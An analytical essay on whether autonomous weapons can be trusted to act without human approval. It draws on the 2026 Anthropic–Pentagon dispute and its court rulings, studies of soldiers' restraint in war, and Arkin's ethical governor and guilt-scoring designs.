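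The clearest example comes from computer security. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it fell to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. If an AI system repairs an isolated computer without approval and makes a mistake, engineers can usually restore the earlier software, but nobody can undo a strike that kills the wrong person. The repair can therefore go ahead with less review than the strike, even if both are urgent.

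The distinction helps less when a ship is under attack, because killing a friendly pilot and losing the ship are both irreversible. It helps much more in a planned attack on a person, since an attacker who waits will often get another chance to strike.

It also suggests dividing the work between the system and people. A defensive system could track an object, aim a gun and warn the crew without approval, since people can usually undo those steps. A person would decide whether to fire whenever there is time. But some non-lethal steps also need care. Jamming a drone may make it crash into someone, and aiming a gun may provoke an enemy to shoot.

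### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said

In 2026 a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the Pentagon turned into a public dispute over who may decide when AI is ready for autonomous weapons. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two exclusions.

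Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly made his case about reliability by late February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied upon to show the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. He concluded that supplying Claude for such weapons would endanger troops and civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also acknowledged that military decisions belong to the government. His separate objection to mass domestic surveillance rested mainly on civil liberties.

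Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the president and the American people decide what the armed forces do, that a company's terms of service must not outweigh the lives of troops, and that a supplier must therefore allow every lawful use. In January he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 27 February, in a post that the court order reproduces, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits.

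Amodei's claim about the technology is compatible with Hegseth's claim about who has authority. A government with the right to decide can still decide badly, and its promise to obey the law does not make a model reliable. Amodei was talking about the most advanced general AI systems of early 2026, not the much simpler software in a gun like the Phalanx, and his statement contains no error rates. Neither he nor Hegseth named a weapon that would have used Claude.

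The court record casts doubt on the idea that Anthropic could stop an operation midway. Its limits were purely contractual. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. Anthropic's head of policy said that Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, and the government did not dispute this account.

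### The litigation

When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth used two different laws to designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude it from defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March.

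On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She noted that the day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close".

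On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law, by two votes to one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever their motive. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic openly manipulates its product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

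Lawyers have criticised how broadly this reasoning could apply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates, which almost any software company has.

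On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work.

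Michael has not softened his position. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's summary of the appeals court's decision lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted, and Amodei said in February that the military was using Claude for operational planning.

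The appeals court's reasoning exposes a problem for anyone who wants weapons with internalised norms, although neither ruling decides whether AI is reliable enough to control a weapon. Such a norm is useful only if the weapon sometimes refuses to do what its user wants, and the user may see that refusal as a malfunction. Katsas gave weight to the risk that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause important operations to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Armies accept a similar risk with soldiers, who have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Omand would reduce the conflict by having commanders set the constraints, so that no company could impose its own. But if commanders can loosen a constraint whenever it gets in the way, it limits the weapon only as much as they want it to.

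## Do soldiers under pressure hold fire because of trained norms or because of procedure?

Anyone who cites trained soldiers as evidence that trained weapons would show restraint assumes that soldiers' own norms hold them back in combat. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes compliance with the law of war, has studied this twice, with different results. In 2004 its researchers advised it to rely on law, orders and punishment, and to put less effort into persuading fighters about values. In 2018 another team found that restraint lasts longer when soldiers see it as part of who they are.

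### Why the two Red Cross studies disagree

*The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004) reviews earlier research on soldiers' behaviour and draws on three surveys. The largest asked some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones what they thought of the rules of war. The second, a more detailed questionnaire, went to about a hundred fighters and former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia. The third asked Red Cross staff who teach the laws of war why they thought fighters break them.

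Fighters in very different cultures accepted the general principles but disagreed about harder cases, such as whether they could attack civilians who were helping the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard explain the gap by moral disengagement, a psychologist's term for the ways people switch off their conscience without giving up their principles. A fighter may see himself as the real victim, think of the enemy as vermin, or argue that the other side did it first. Being in a group weakens his sense of responsibility, and obeying orders lets him shift it to his superiors. The change is gradual, because each act makes the next easier to justify.

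*The Roots of Behaviour in War* concludes that appeals to values are a weak defence, since a fighter can bend his values to suit the circumstances. He may persuade himself that killing a prisoner is fair, but he will find it harder to persuade himself that it is legal. The study therefore recommends training, strict orders, and punishment even for offences well short of war crimes. It also found that violations seem to follow more often from a lack of clear orders than from orders to commit them. The "norms" it advises the Red Cross to stress are legal rules, so its advice favours procedure over internalised norms.

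*The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) covers eight armed forces and groups, from regular armies to cattle-keepers' militias in South Sudan. For the armies, it draws on research by Andrew Bell, who used interviews and survey experiments with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some received no other information. Others learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. Officers' support fell furthest when they heard both objections, and each objection reduced support more among officers than among other ranks. Another experiment varied how many comrades opposed an attack. Opposition made soldiers more cautious, but additional opponents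 made less difference once half the group was opposed.

Soldiers in both armies said that the threat of punishment under military law influenced them strongly, though less than informal norms and "army values" did. Terry and McQuinn therefore want armies to teach the values behind the law as well as the law itself. Another reason is that small units in counter-insurgency fight far from senior commanders and military courts, so a soldier's own standards may be the only ones present.

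The two teams studied very different people and asked them different questions. The 2004 questionnaires went to fighters from recent civil wars, many of whom had suffered violence themselves. Bell's subjects belonged to standing armies with regular training and promotion, which can give a soldier an identity he wants to live up to. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard compared the principles fighters accepted with what they said they would do, while Bell tested what changed soldiers' advice about a hypothetical attack. Neither team observed conduct in combat, and soldiers may well prefer to attribute their restraint to honour rather than fear of punishment. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* adds that the 2018 study does not fully control for other differences between the groups and their wars.

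The two studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard accept that conduct based on conviction lasts longer than conduct under constraint, and Terry and McQuinn still want armies to write the law into doctrine and enforce it. The values Terry and McQuinn credit also come partly from the institution. The Australian Army, for example, added "respect" to its official values in 2013 after a series of sexual abuse scandals, and a soldier's career depends partly on living up to those values.

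Terry and McQuinn distinguish soldiers who calculate rewards and punishments, soldiers who conform because their unit expects it, and soldiers for whom restraint has become part of their identity. Only the last group has internalised the norm in the strict sense. A soldier who holds back because his comrades would disapprove is under a form of supervision, even if nobody gives an order. The experiment on comrades' opinions is mainly evidence of such conformity.

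Fighters who spare a hospital may have reasons other than respect for medical care, so their good conduct can be misleading. When fighting reached the town of Kodok, South Sudan, in April 2017, fighters left the hospital's padlocked wooden doors shut but looted everything else, including the Red Cross's own compound. The Red Cross had been sending messages to commanders at every level, and its later analysis concluded that a major reason for the order to protect the hospital was a wish to keep the population in place.

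### What American soldiers in Iraq reported

The best-known figures on soldiers' attitudes come from a survey mainly about mental health. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a team from the Army Surgeon General's office questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006. This was the first survey in the series to ask about ethics.

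*Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines surveyed agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. According to Human Rights First, 17% in each service agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. The Sun Journal reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and that about a third of the troops had insulted or cursed at civilians. Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

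About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians, which the survey defined as stealing from them or unnecessarily damaging their property, hitting them or kicking them. The true figure may be higher. A later paper in *The Lancet* puts the figure for soldiers at 13% for property damage alone, which is consistent with the official 10% only if almost no Marines mistreated anyone. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, credited leaders and training when she told reporters that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, but her own survey contradicted her claim that they had not acted.

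Even so, these troops reported behaving better than their attitudes would suggest. Most did not endorse respect for civilians, yet roughly nine in ten said they had not mistreated any. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard had found the opposite pattern among fighters who accepted the principles but were less willing to apply them. If the Americans' answers were honest, something other than personal conviction was restraining many of them. It could have been discipline, fear of a court martial or a lack of contact with Iraqis, since many troops rarely left their bases. The roboticist Ronald Arkin cites failings like those in the survey as a reason to think machines could do better, but the results are also a problem for anyone who wants to model machines on soldiers' convictions.

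A survey the following year found no improvement, and the American general commanding central Iraq ordered a training programme. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed it in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Each level of command taught the one below it, showing short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then following a script to discuss looting, killing civilians, the rules of engagement and the duty to report misconduct.

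The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed in August 2007, before the training, with 421 surveyed about three months after it.

| Soldiers who reported that they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
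| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

These are large changes for such a short course, although the fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. The share of soldiers who said their unit ignored the rules of engagement barely changed, from about 3% to 2.6%.

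The study cannot establish that the training caused the improvement, because it had no comparison brigade and its anonymous surveys could not be used to follow individual soldiers. Soldiers also had more reason to give the approved answers after hearing from their commanders what good conduct looked like. Warner and colleagues reply that in the wider 2007 survey, soldiers who had spent more time in Iraq reported worse conduct, so time alone should have made the results worse.

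That reply leaves out a possible lull in the fighting. Combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the brigade. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds of mistreating civilians by about 7%, so ten points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress made no difference to mistreatment once the analysis took combat into account. The later group had been in Iraq for some ten months or more, compared with three or four months for the earlier group, yet about half of each group had come under attack or been ambushed since deploying. The later months were therefore probably quieter, which may account for some of the improvement.

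Even if the training accounts for the whole effect, it is hard to credit norms rather than procedure, because a general ordered the training, lawyers reviewed it, and sergeants delivered it from a script. Much of its content clearly stated what leaders expected.

### Officers and unit discipline

Longer training seems to instil norms more deeply. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, surveyed 1,126 American officer trainees at the start or end of their courses. Some were at the West Point military academy, whose four-year course gives the most hours of the three training routes to ethics and the law of war. The others were in part-time training at civilian universities or on a three-month course. Bell asked whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths.

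At the start, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit first. By the end, West Point cadets put civilians first, while trainees in the other two programmes had changed little or not at all. Civilian students did not change over their years at university, so age and general education are unlikely to explain the cadets' shift. The shorter courses had an effect when trainees had to weigh civilians against a military objective rather than against comrades. It seems to take less training to persuade an officer to give up a target than to endanger his own soldiers.

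Bell also asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their leaders, and they reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers did, although both groups enforced ordinary rules about equally. This suggests that West Point taught something more specific than strictness. Veterans whose leaders told them that protecting civilians was "the right thing to do" were also much more likely to say that their unit had made it a priority. The link remained after adjusting for unit discipline, enemy threat and time under fire. However, each veteran described both the leader and the unit, so someone proud of his unit might have described both favourably.

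Throughout, the norm reached the soldiers through a superior who talked about and enforced it. Terry and McQuinn cite separate conflict data suggesting that American units whose officers had more of this training used less violence against civilians. An officer's internalised norm can therefore act as oversight of everyone under his command. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, a paper on American operations in Iraq, also lists poor unit discipline and low levels of training as key indicators of misconduct.

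Devorah Manekin, a political scientist, surveyed and interviewed former Israeli soldiers who served during the second Palestinian uprising. In *Violence Against Civilians in the Second Intifada* (2013), she found that soldiers who spent longer deployed among Palestinian civilians took part in more violence that nobody had ordered. Strong discipline within the unit weakened this effect. If training had fixed these soldiers' norms permanently, the length of a deployment should have mattered much less. Her later book, *Regular Soldiers, Irregular War* (2020), points to the limits of discipline, since an army that controls its soldiers tightly can stop them from beating people on their own initiative but can also rely on them to carry out harsh orders.

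A small unit's norms can also conflict with the law. In 2020 an official Australian inquiry found credible evidence that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. According to the inquiry, none of the killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle, and nobody involved claimed to have thought them lawful. Some soldiers carried spare weapons to place beside bodies, so that photographs taken after a raid would make the dead look like legitimate targets. The special forces belonged to the army whose values Terry and McQuinn had praised in 2018, and had probably received more training than most of its soldiers. But Terry and McQuinn had also warned that loyalty to comrades can override loyalty to the army, and that bonds between comrades are especially strong in special forces.

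The killings are also poor evidence that procedure makes soldiers hold fire, because the photographs were a check and the soldiers knew how to defeat it. A check that depends on evidence from the people under suspicion works only if some of them are honest.

### Did tighter rules in Afghanistan save civilians?

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops under fire from a building could still defend themselves, but he wanted them to consider withdrawing if they could do so safely. He had military as well as humane reasons. Terry and McQuinn cite a survey experiment in Afghanistan in which harm by international forces increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the international forces.

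The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths before and after the change.

| Civilian deaths attributed to | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International and Afghan government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Air strikes by those forces | 552 | 359 | 171 |

These deaths fell even though the number of American troops roughly tripled between early 2009 and late 2010, and deaths caused by the Taliban and other insurgents rose. The largest fall was in deaths from air strikes, which the new rules addressed most directly. The fall can't be tied neatly to McChrystal's order, because an earlier commander had already issued a milder directive in 2008 and McChrystal's order covered only half of 2009. He also changed where and how his troops fought, so the rules on air strikes can't explain the whole fall. Still, a change in orders is a more plausible explanation than better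 norms, which tens of thousands of newly arrived soldiers are unlikely to have suddenly acquired.

The Trump administration relaxed limits on air strikes in 2017, which offers a rough test in the other direction. Neta Crawford, of Brown University's Costs of War project, calculated that the number of civilians killed by international air strikes rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019. American aircraft released more than five times as many bombs and missiles in 2019 as in 2016, so deaths per weapon did not increase. Civilian deaths seem to have risen because the looser rules allowed many more attacks, and pilots need not have become more careless.

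Rules of engagement can restrain soldiers without being consulted in the moment. If a commander has ruled out bombing a house, the pilot never has to decide whether a person at the window is a child. But McChrystal did not think rules were enough. In his directive, he conceded that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation, and he told his troops to internalise his intent.

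### Deliberate abuse and mistaken identity

Most of the evidence so far concerns acts that soldiers have time to think about. A soldier who kicks a prisoner, steals from a house or plants a weapon knows what he is doing, so a stronger norm could directly reduce such acts.

A soldier who shoots a farmer after mistaking his shovel for a rifle has made a different kind of error, and he may care a great deal about civilians. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. American investigators found that the crew had meant to hit another building, which they believed insurgents had occupied. The crew were poorly briefed, some of their equipment had failed, and what they could see did not match the description they had received. They could have had more respect for hospitals and still not known that they were looking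 at one, but they might have held fire if they had insisted on being more certain of their target.

Signal detection theory separates two things that could have helped: how well an observer can tell a threat from a harmless object, and how much evidence the observer demands before acting. Suppose 1,000 people approach a checkpoint and ten of them are attackers.

| Guard | Attackers shot (of 10) | Civilians shot (of 990) |
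|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guard, who shoots 90% of attackers and 5% of civilians | 9 | About 50 |
| Equally perceptive guard who demands more evidence | 7 | About 10 |
| More perceptive guard, or one with a better view | 9 | About 10 |

The ordinary guard is right about 95% of the people who approach, yet most of those he shoots are civilians, because attackers are rare. A norm of holding fire when in doubt makes him act like the second guard. It spares about forty civilians, but two more attackers get through, and they may kill the guard and others. Perceptual training, better sights or a barrier that makes people stop further away can spare as many civilians without letting more attackers through. Placing the barrier is a matter of procedure, and the barrier helps even a guard with poor norms.

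### Can training improve a split-second decision?

A person who has recognised a civilian may still shoot because their finger is already moving. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) tested this in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, using a laboratory shooting game in which young adults had to fire at hostile figures and spare civilians. Those who shot more civilians tended to be worse at cancelling a response they had already begun. A general tendency to move impulsively did not predict these errors.

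The researchers then had some players practise withholding responses on a computer, while a comparison group practised searching for objects on a screen. The players who had practised withholding later shot fewer civilians. Because the researchers controlled who did which exercise, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the evidence from Iraq.

But nobody was shooting back at these players, and they could not kill anyone. It is uncertain how far the benefit would carry over to combat, or how long it would last. The exercises also made the players better at stopping without teaching them anything about the value of civilian life, and someone who wanted to kill civilians could acquire the same skill. Some of what looks like a soldier's internalised norm may be this ability to stop in time.

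A soldier's skill at cancelling a movement he has begun matters little for a machine, which has no half-finished movement to cancel unless its designers build in a delay. His ability to recognise what he sees is therefore the more useful comparison for autonomous weapons.

Fear makes it harder to recognise who is a threat. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) reports an experiment in which 36 police officers faced video suspects who either drew a gun and fired or surrendered. In half of the tests, a small cannon could fire plastic bullets at the officers, and in those tests they shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. They looked at the same parts of the scene with or without the cannon, which suggests they were acting more on what they expected than on what they saw. A machine without fear might avoid this bias, though it could learn a similar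 one from training examples in which most people are armed.

Expectations affect decisions to shoot even without plastic bullets. *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), by Wilson and colleagues, reports two small experiments in which volunteers with infrared guns confronted research assistants playing friends and enemies. Volunteers shot more friends by mistake when most of the people they met were enemies. Those who were quickest to fire at enemies were also more likely to shoot friends. On a real operation, a soldier gets many of his expectations from a briefing, so an officer who tells his platoon that everyone in a valley is hostile influences decisions that will later seem instinctive.

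Fatigue can undermine values as well as perception. Terry and McQuinn describe a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College in which instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many took part. They were shocked when the college later played back anonymous recordings, and said nothing else had taught them as much. The college now includes ethical training under stress, which Terry and McQuinn report has significantly strengthened cadets' norms. The cadets presumably knew the rules and would have endorsed them in a classroom, so a good survey answer is weak evidence of what a tired soldier will do.

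### When fast judgement is reliable

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition he admired. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without both, people may still feel confident, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

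A case from the 1991 Gulf War comes close to meeting these conditions. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes an air defence officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester who saw a radar contact approaching from the Kuwaiti coast. It could have been an American attack aircraft returning from a raid or an Iraqi missile of similar size and speed. He felt almost at once that it was a missile, had it shot down, and was right, but he could not explain how he knew. After analysing the case, Klein suggested that the officer had noticed where the contact first appeared. The missile flew lower than the aircraft did, so radar first picked it up further from the coast. The officer had watched many aircraft return along that route, and each safe return had confirmed what a friendly one looked like.

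He had much less experience with missiles, and he could easily have been wrong. The crew of the USS Gettysburg also had to tell returning aircraft from missiles, and they fired at their own side's aircraft. One ship's success can't establish how often such intuition works, but it does show that the expertise depends on practice. Missile defence crews can get much of that practice from a simulator, because the physics of aircraft and missiles is fairly regular.

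Close combat among civilians meets the conditions poorly. An insurgent may dress like a farmer, and will change his behaviour once soldiers learn to recognise it. Feedback is often late, ambiguous or absent. A patrol that fires at a figure on a roof and moves on may never learn who it was. The feedback is also lopsided. A soldier who wrongly holds fire may find out within a second, when the other person shoots, but one who wrongly fires may go on believing that he killed an enemy. Experience alone could therefore teach soldiers to shoot sooner and with more confidence.

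Armies can supply some of the missing feedback. In a realistic exercise, a soldier learns immediately that he has shot a man holding a telephone, and a patrol can learn from an investigation who was on the roof. Commanders have to organise and pay for both procedures. Soldiers also need continued practice to keep the skill, and they will get less of it if machines take over these decisions.

### How far each depends on the other

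Internalised norms probably matter most when a soldier recognises a wrong and has a moment to resist it while nobody is watching. A prisoner in a back room depends on them because no court can intervene in time. But the evidence that norms are enough in such cases is weak, since most of it is what soldiers say about themselves or their units. The Australian killings also suggest that a close-knit group can replace an army's norms with its own.

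Supporters of internalised norms are right that review rarely restrains a soldier in the final second, but his reaction depends on more than norms. It also depends on how well he can see, whether he can stop a movement he has begun, and what he expects to meet. Someone else has often decided where he stands, what warning people receive before they reach him, and whether he may fire at a house. These earlier decisions are procedure, and the fall in deaths from air strikes in Afghanistan is the strongest sign that they save lives.

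Procedure also creates the norms. West Point spends four years instilling them, and even the 90 minutes of training in Iraq took a general's order. The norms then need maintenance. The soldiers Manekin studied behaved worse as their deployments lengthened, and the military expert David Kilcullen told Terry and McQuinn that a unit's leader must restate the limits as soon as possible after the unit has lost someone. None of these studies tested an army that trained its recruits well and then stopped supervising them.

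Procedure also depends on norms. A military court can try only the cases that reach it, and before the training in Iraq, 36% of soldiers said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. When few soldiers will report abuses, the threat of punishment is weak however severe the law is. Norms and oversight are therefore poor substitutes for each other, because each partly depends on the other. A soldier who fires without permission has still trained for years under supervision, and he knows he may be questioned afterwards. His restraint is a precedent for a weapon that acts without approval in the moment only if people test the weapon beforehand, limit where it can be used and investigate what it does, rather than rely on its norms alone.

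## How could norms be built into a weapon?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, started from soldiers' poor record and asked whether a machine could do better. With funding from the US Army's research office, his laboratory designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a component between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor allows, changes or blocks it.

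### How the ethical governor decides

An attack has to pass five checks:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The system is certain enough about what the target is. Commanders set the required level of certainty before the mission.
3. No prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement applies.
4. The rules of engagement require the attack. It is not enough that they allow it.
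5. The expected harm to civilians and their property is acceptable, given the target's importance.

In one of the team's simulations, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. Its control software proposes a strike because by default it attacks every enemy it identifies. The governor then goes through its prohibitions, one of which applies when an identified target is close to a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the strike without reaching the fourth and fifth checks and reports the reason to the human commander.

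The drone has no concept of a funeral. If the same mourners had gathered in an ordinary field, this prohibition would not have protected them.

In a second simulation, from 2009, the software reaches the last check. An enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out an attack, and the drone's orders require it to engage enemy convoys. The software picks its most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb with a 90% chance of destroying the convoy. It then searches for a place to release the bomb, rejecting any that would damage the hospital. It finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The prototype allows a low level of civilian harm for a target of this importance, so the drone attacks.

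The published procedure is flawed because it considers a less destructive weapon only if it cannot find an acceptable release point for the more effective one. The drone also carried missiles, each with a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, but the software never checked whether they could do so without endangering the taxi. The law requires attackers to choose their weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm. However, anyone who reads the procedure can see the flaw, and a programmer could fix it in an afternoon, whereas faults in a learned system are much harder to find.

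The philosopher Don Howard, in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, claims that a drone with Arkin's governor would not have fired on the hospital in Kunduz, because it would have had the hospital's coordinates and could have recognised a red cross or red crescent. This is doubtful, because American investigators found that the gunship had taken off without its list of protected sites, and that the hospital had no red cross or red crescent that the crew could easily have seen at night. A governor with the same view and no list might also have allowed the attack. Engineers could prevent a repeat by making the weapon unable to arm until someone has loaded the list, which would be more dependable than recognising the building from the air.

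### Guilt as a number

Arkin's team also designed an "ethical adaptor", which restricts a robot's weapons after something has gone wrong. It adapts a psychological model of human guilt, though Arkin and colleagues make clear that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it predicted with the damage it can detect or that people report. It then adds to a running total:

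guilt added = importance factor × (friendly casualties × ∞ + civilian casualties × 1 + excess civilian casualties × 50 + excess building damage × 25)

"Excess" means harm beyond what the target's importance allowed. The software scores it by how far off the robot's prediction was. Any friendly casualty immediately raises the total to its maximum, 100 in the simulation.

In the team's example, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. Troops on the ground then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The mission is of medium importance, which gives a factor of 0.75, and each prediction was wrong by one level:

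0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This is enough to disable the helicopter's guided bombs. It attacks its next target with missiles, again harms more civilians than it predicted, and reaches the maximum. All its weapons then shut down until an operator overrides the restriction or people review the mission. It can still do reconnaissance.

The two deaths contribute only 1.5 points. Nearly all the rest comes from the failed predictions, so a robot that had predicted both deaths and judged them acceptable would have gained almost no guilt. The function mostly measures prediction error, which is useful in a safety device because a weapon that keeps misjudging its effects should lose the use of its most destructive munitions.

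The importance factor is harder to defend. The same error would add 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. The robot could therefore keep its weapons for longer after a mistake on a more important mission, even though its sensors would be no better. Human fighters make a similar excuse when they appeal to the importance of their cause. Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose all these numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea, so the designer of a real system could leave the importance factor out.

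The adaptor also depends on information about the results of an attack. In the example, troops nearby reported the deaths, but a drone far behind enemy lines may get no such report. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack, such as the Harpy, has no later attacks for the adaptor to restrict.

### Why Arkin thinks machines could do better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot could eventually behave better than human soldiers, though he does not expect it to behave perfectly. A robot has no fear or anger. It could carry better sensors and combine information from more sources in the time available. It could also report abuses by the soldiers around it, who might behave better because it was there.

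Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts the story they already believe. He cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine need not have this weakness, but Arkin's governor would not correct it. If the perception software confidently labels an airliner as a fighter, the governor applies its rules correctly to false information.

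His most persuasive point is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when in doubt and risk only a machine. This would ease the trade-off a checkpoint guard faces between self-protection and holding fire.

Arkin's argument does not apply to the weapons with the least time to act, such as the Phalanx, because they protect people as well as themselves. It therefore works best for a robot that searches buildings or watches a road, where a human supervisor may also have time to help.

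The governor's future has been uncertain since Arkin's team delivered it. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback". The design assumed that a robot could reliably identify its targets and estimate its own certainty, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledged was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but the governor still depends on it.

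### Omand's weights

In Engelsberg Ideas, Omand lists questions that a person approving an attack has to answer, such as how reliable the intelligence is, how many civilians may die, whether there is a less harmful way to achieve the aim, and whether the attack can wait. He regards these as "weighted trade-offs" that a trained AI system could calculate, using the weights that commanders assign. He gives no formula, but the simplest version would be:

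score = military value − (weight per death × expected civilian deaths)

The weapon attacks if the score is above zero. Suppose a target has a military value of 6, the weapon expects 0.5 civilian deaths (for example, an even chance of killing one person), and the commander has set a weight of 10 per death. The score is 6 − (10 × 0.5) = 1, so the weapon attacks. If the sensors have detected only half of the danger to civilians, the true expectation is one death and the true score is 6 − 10 = −4. The weapon has then applied the commander's weight correctly but made an attack that the same weight would have ruled out if its estimate of deaths had been accurate.

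| Situation | Expected deaths | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weapon calculates | 0.5 | 10 | +1 |
| The true position | 1.0 | 10 | −4 |
| Same faulty sensors, with the weight doubled | 0.5 | 20 | −4 |
| Sensors miss everyone, with the weight doubled | 0 | 20 | +6 |

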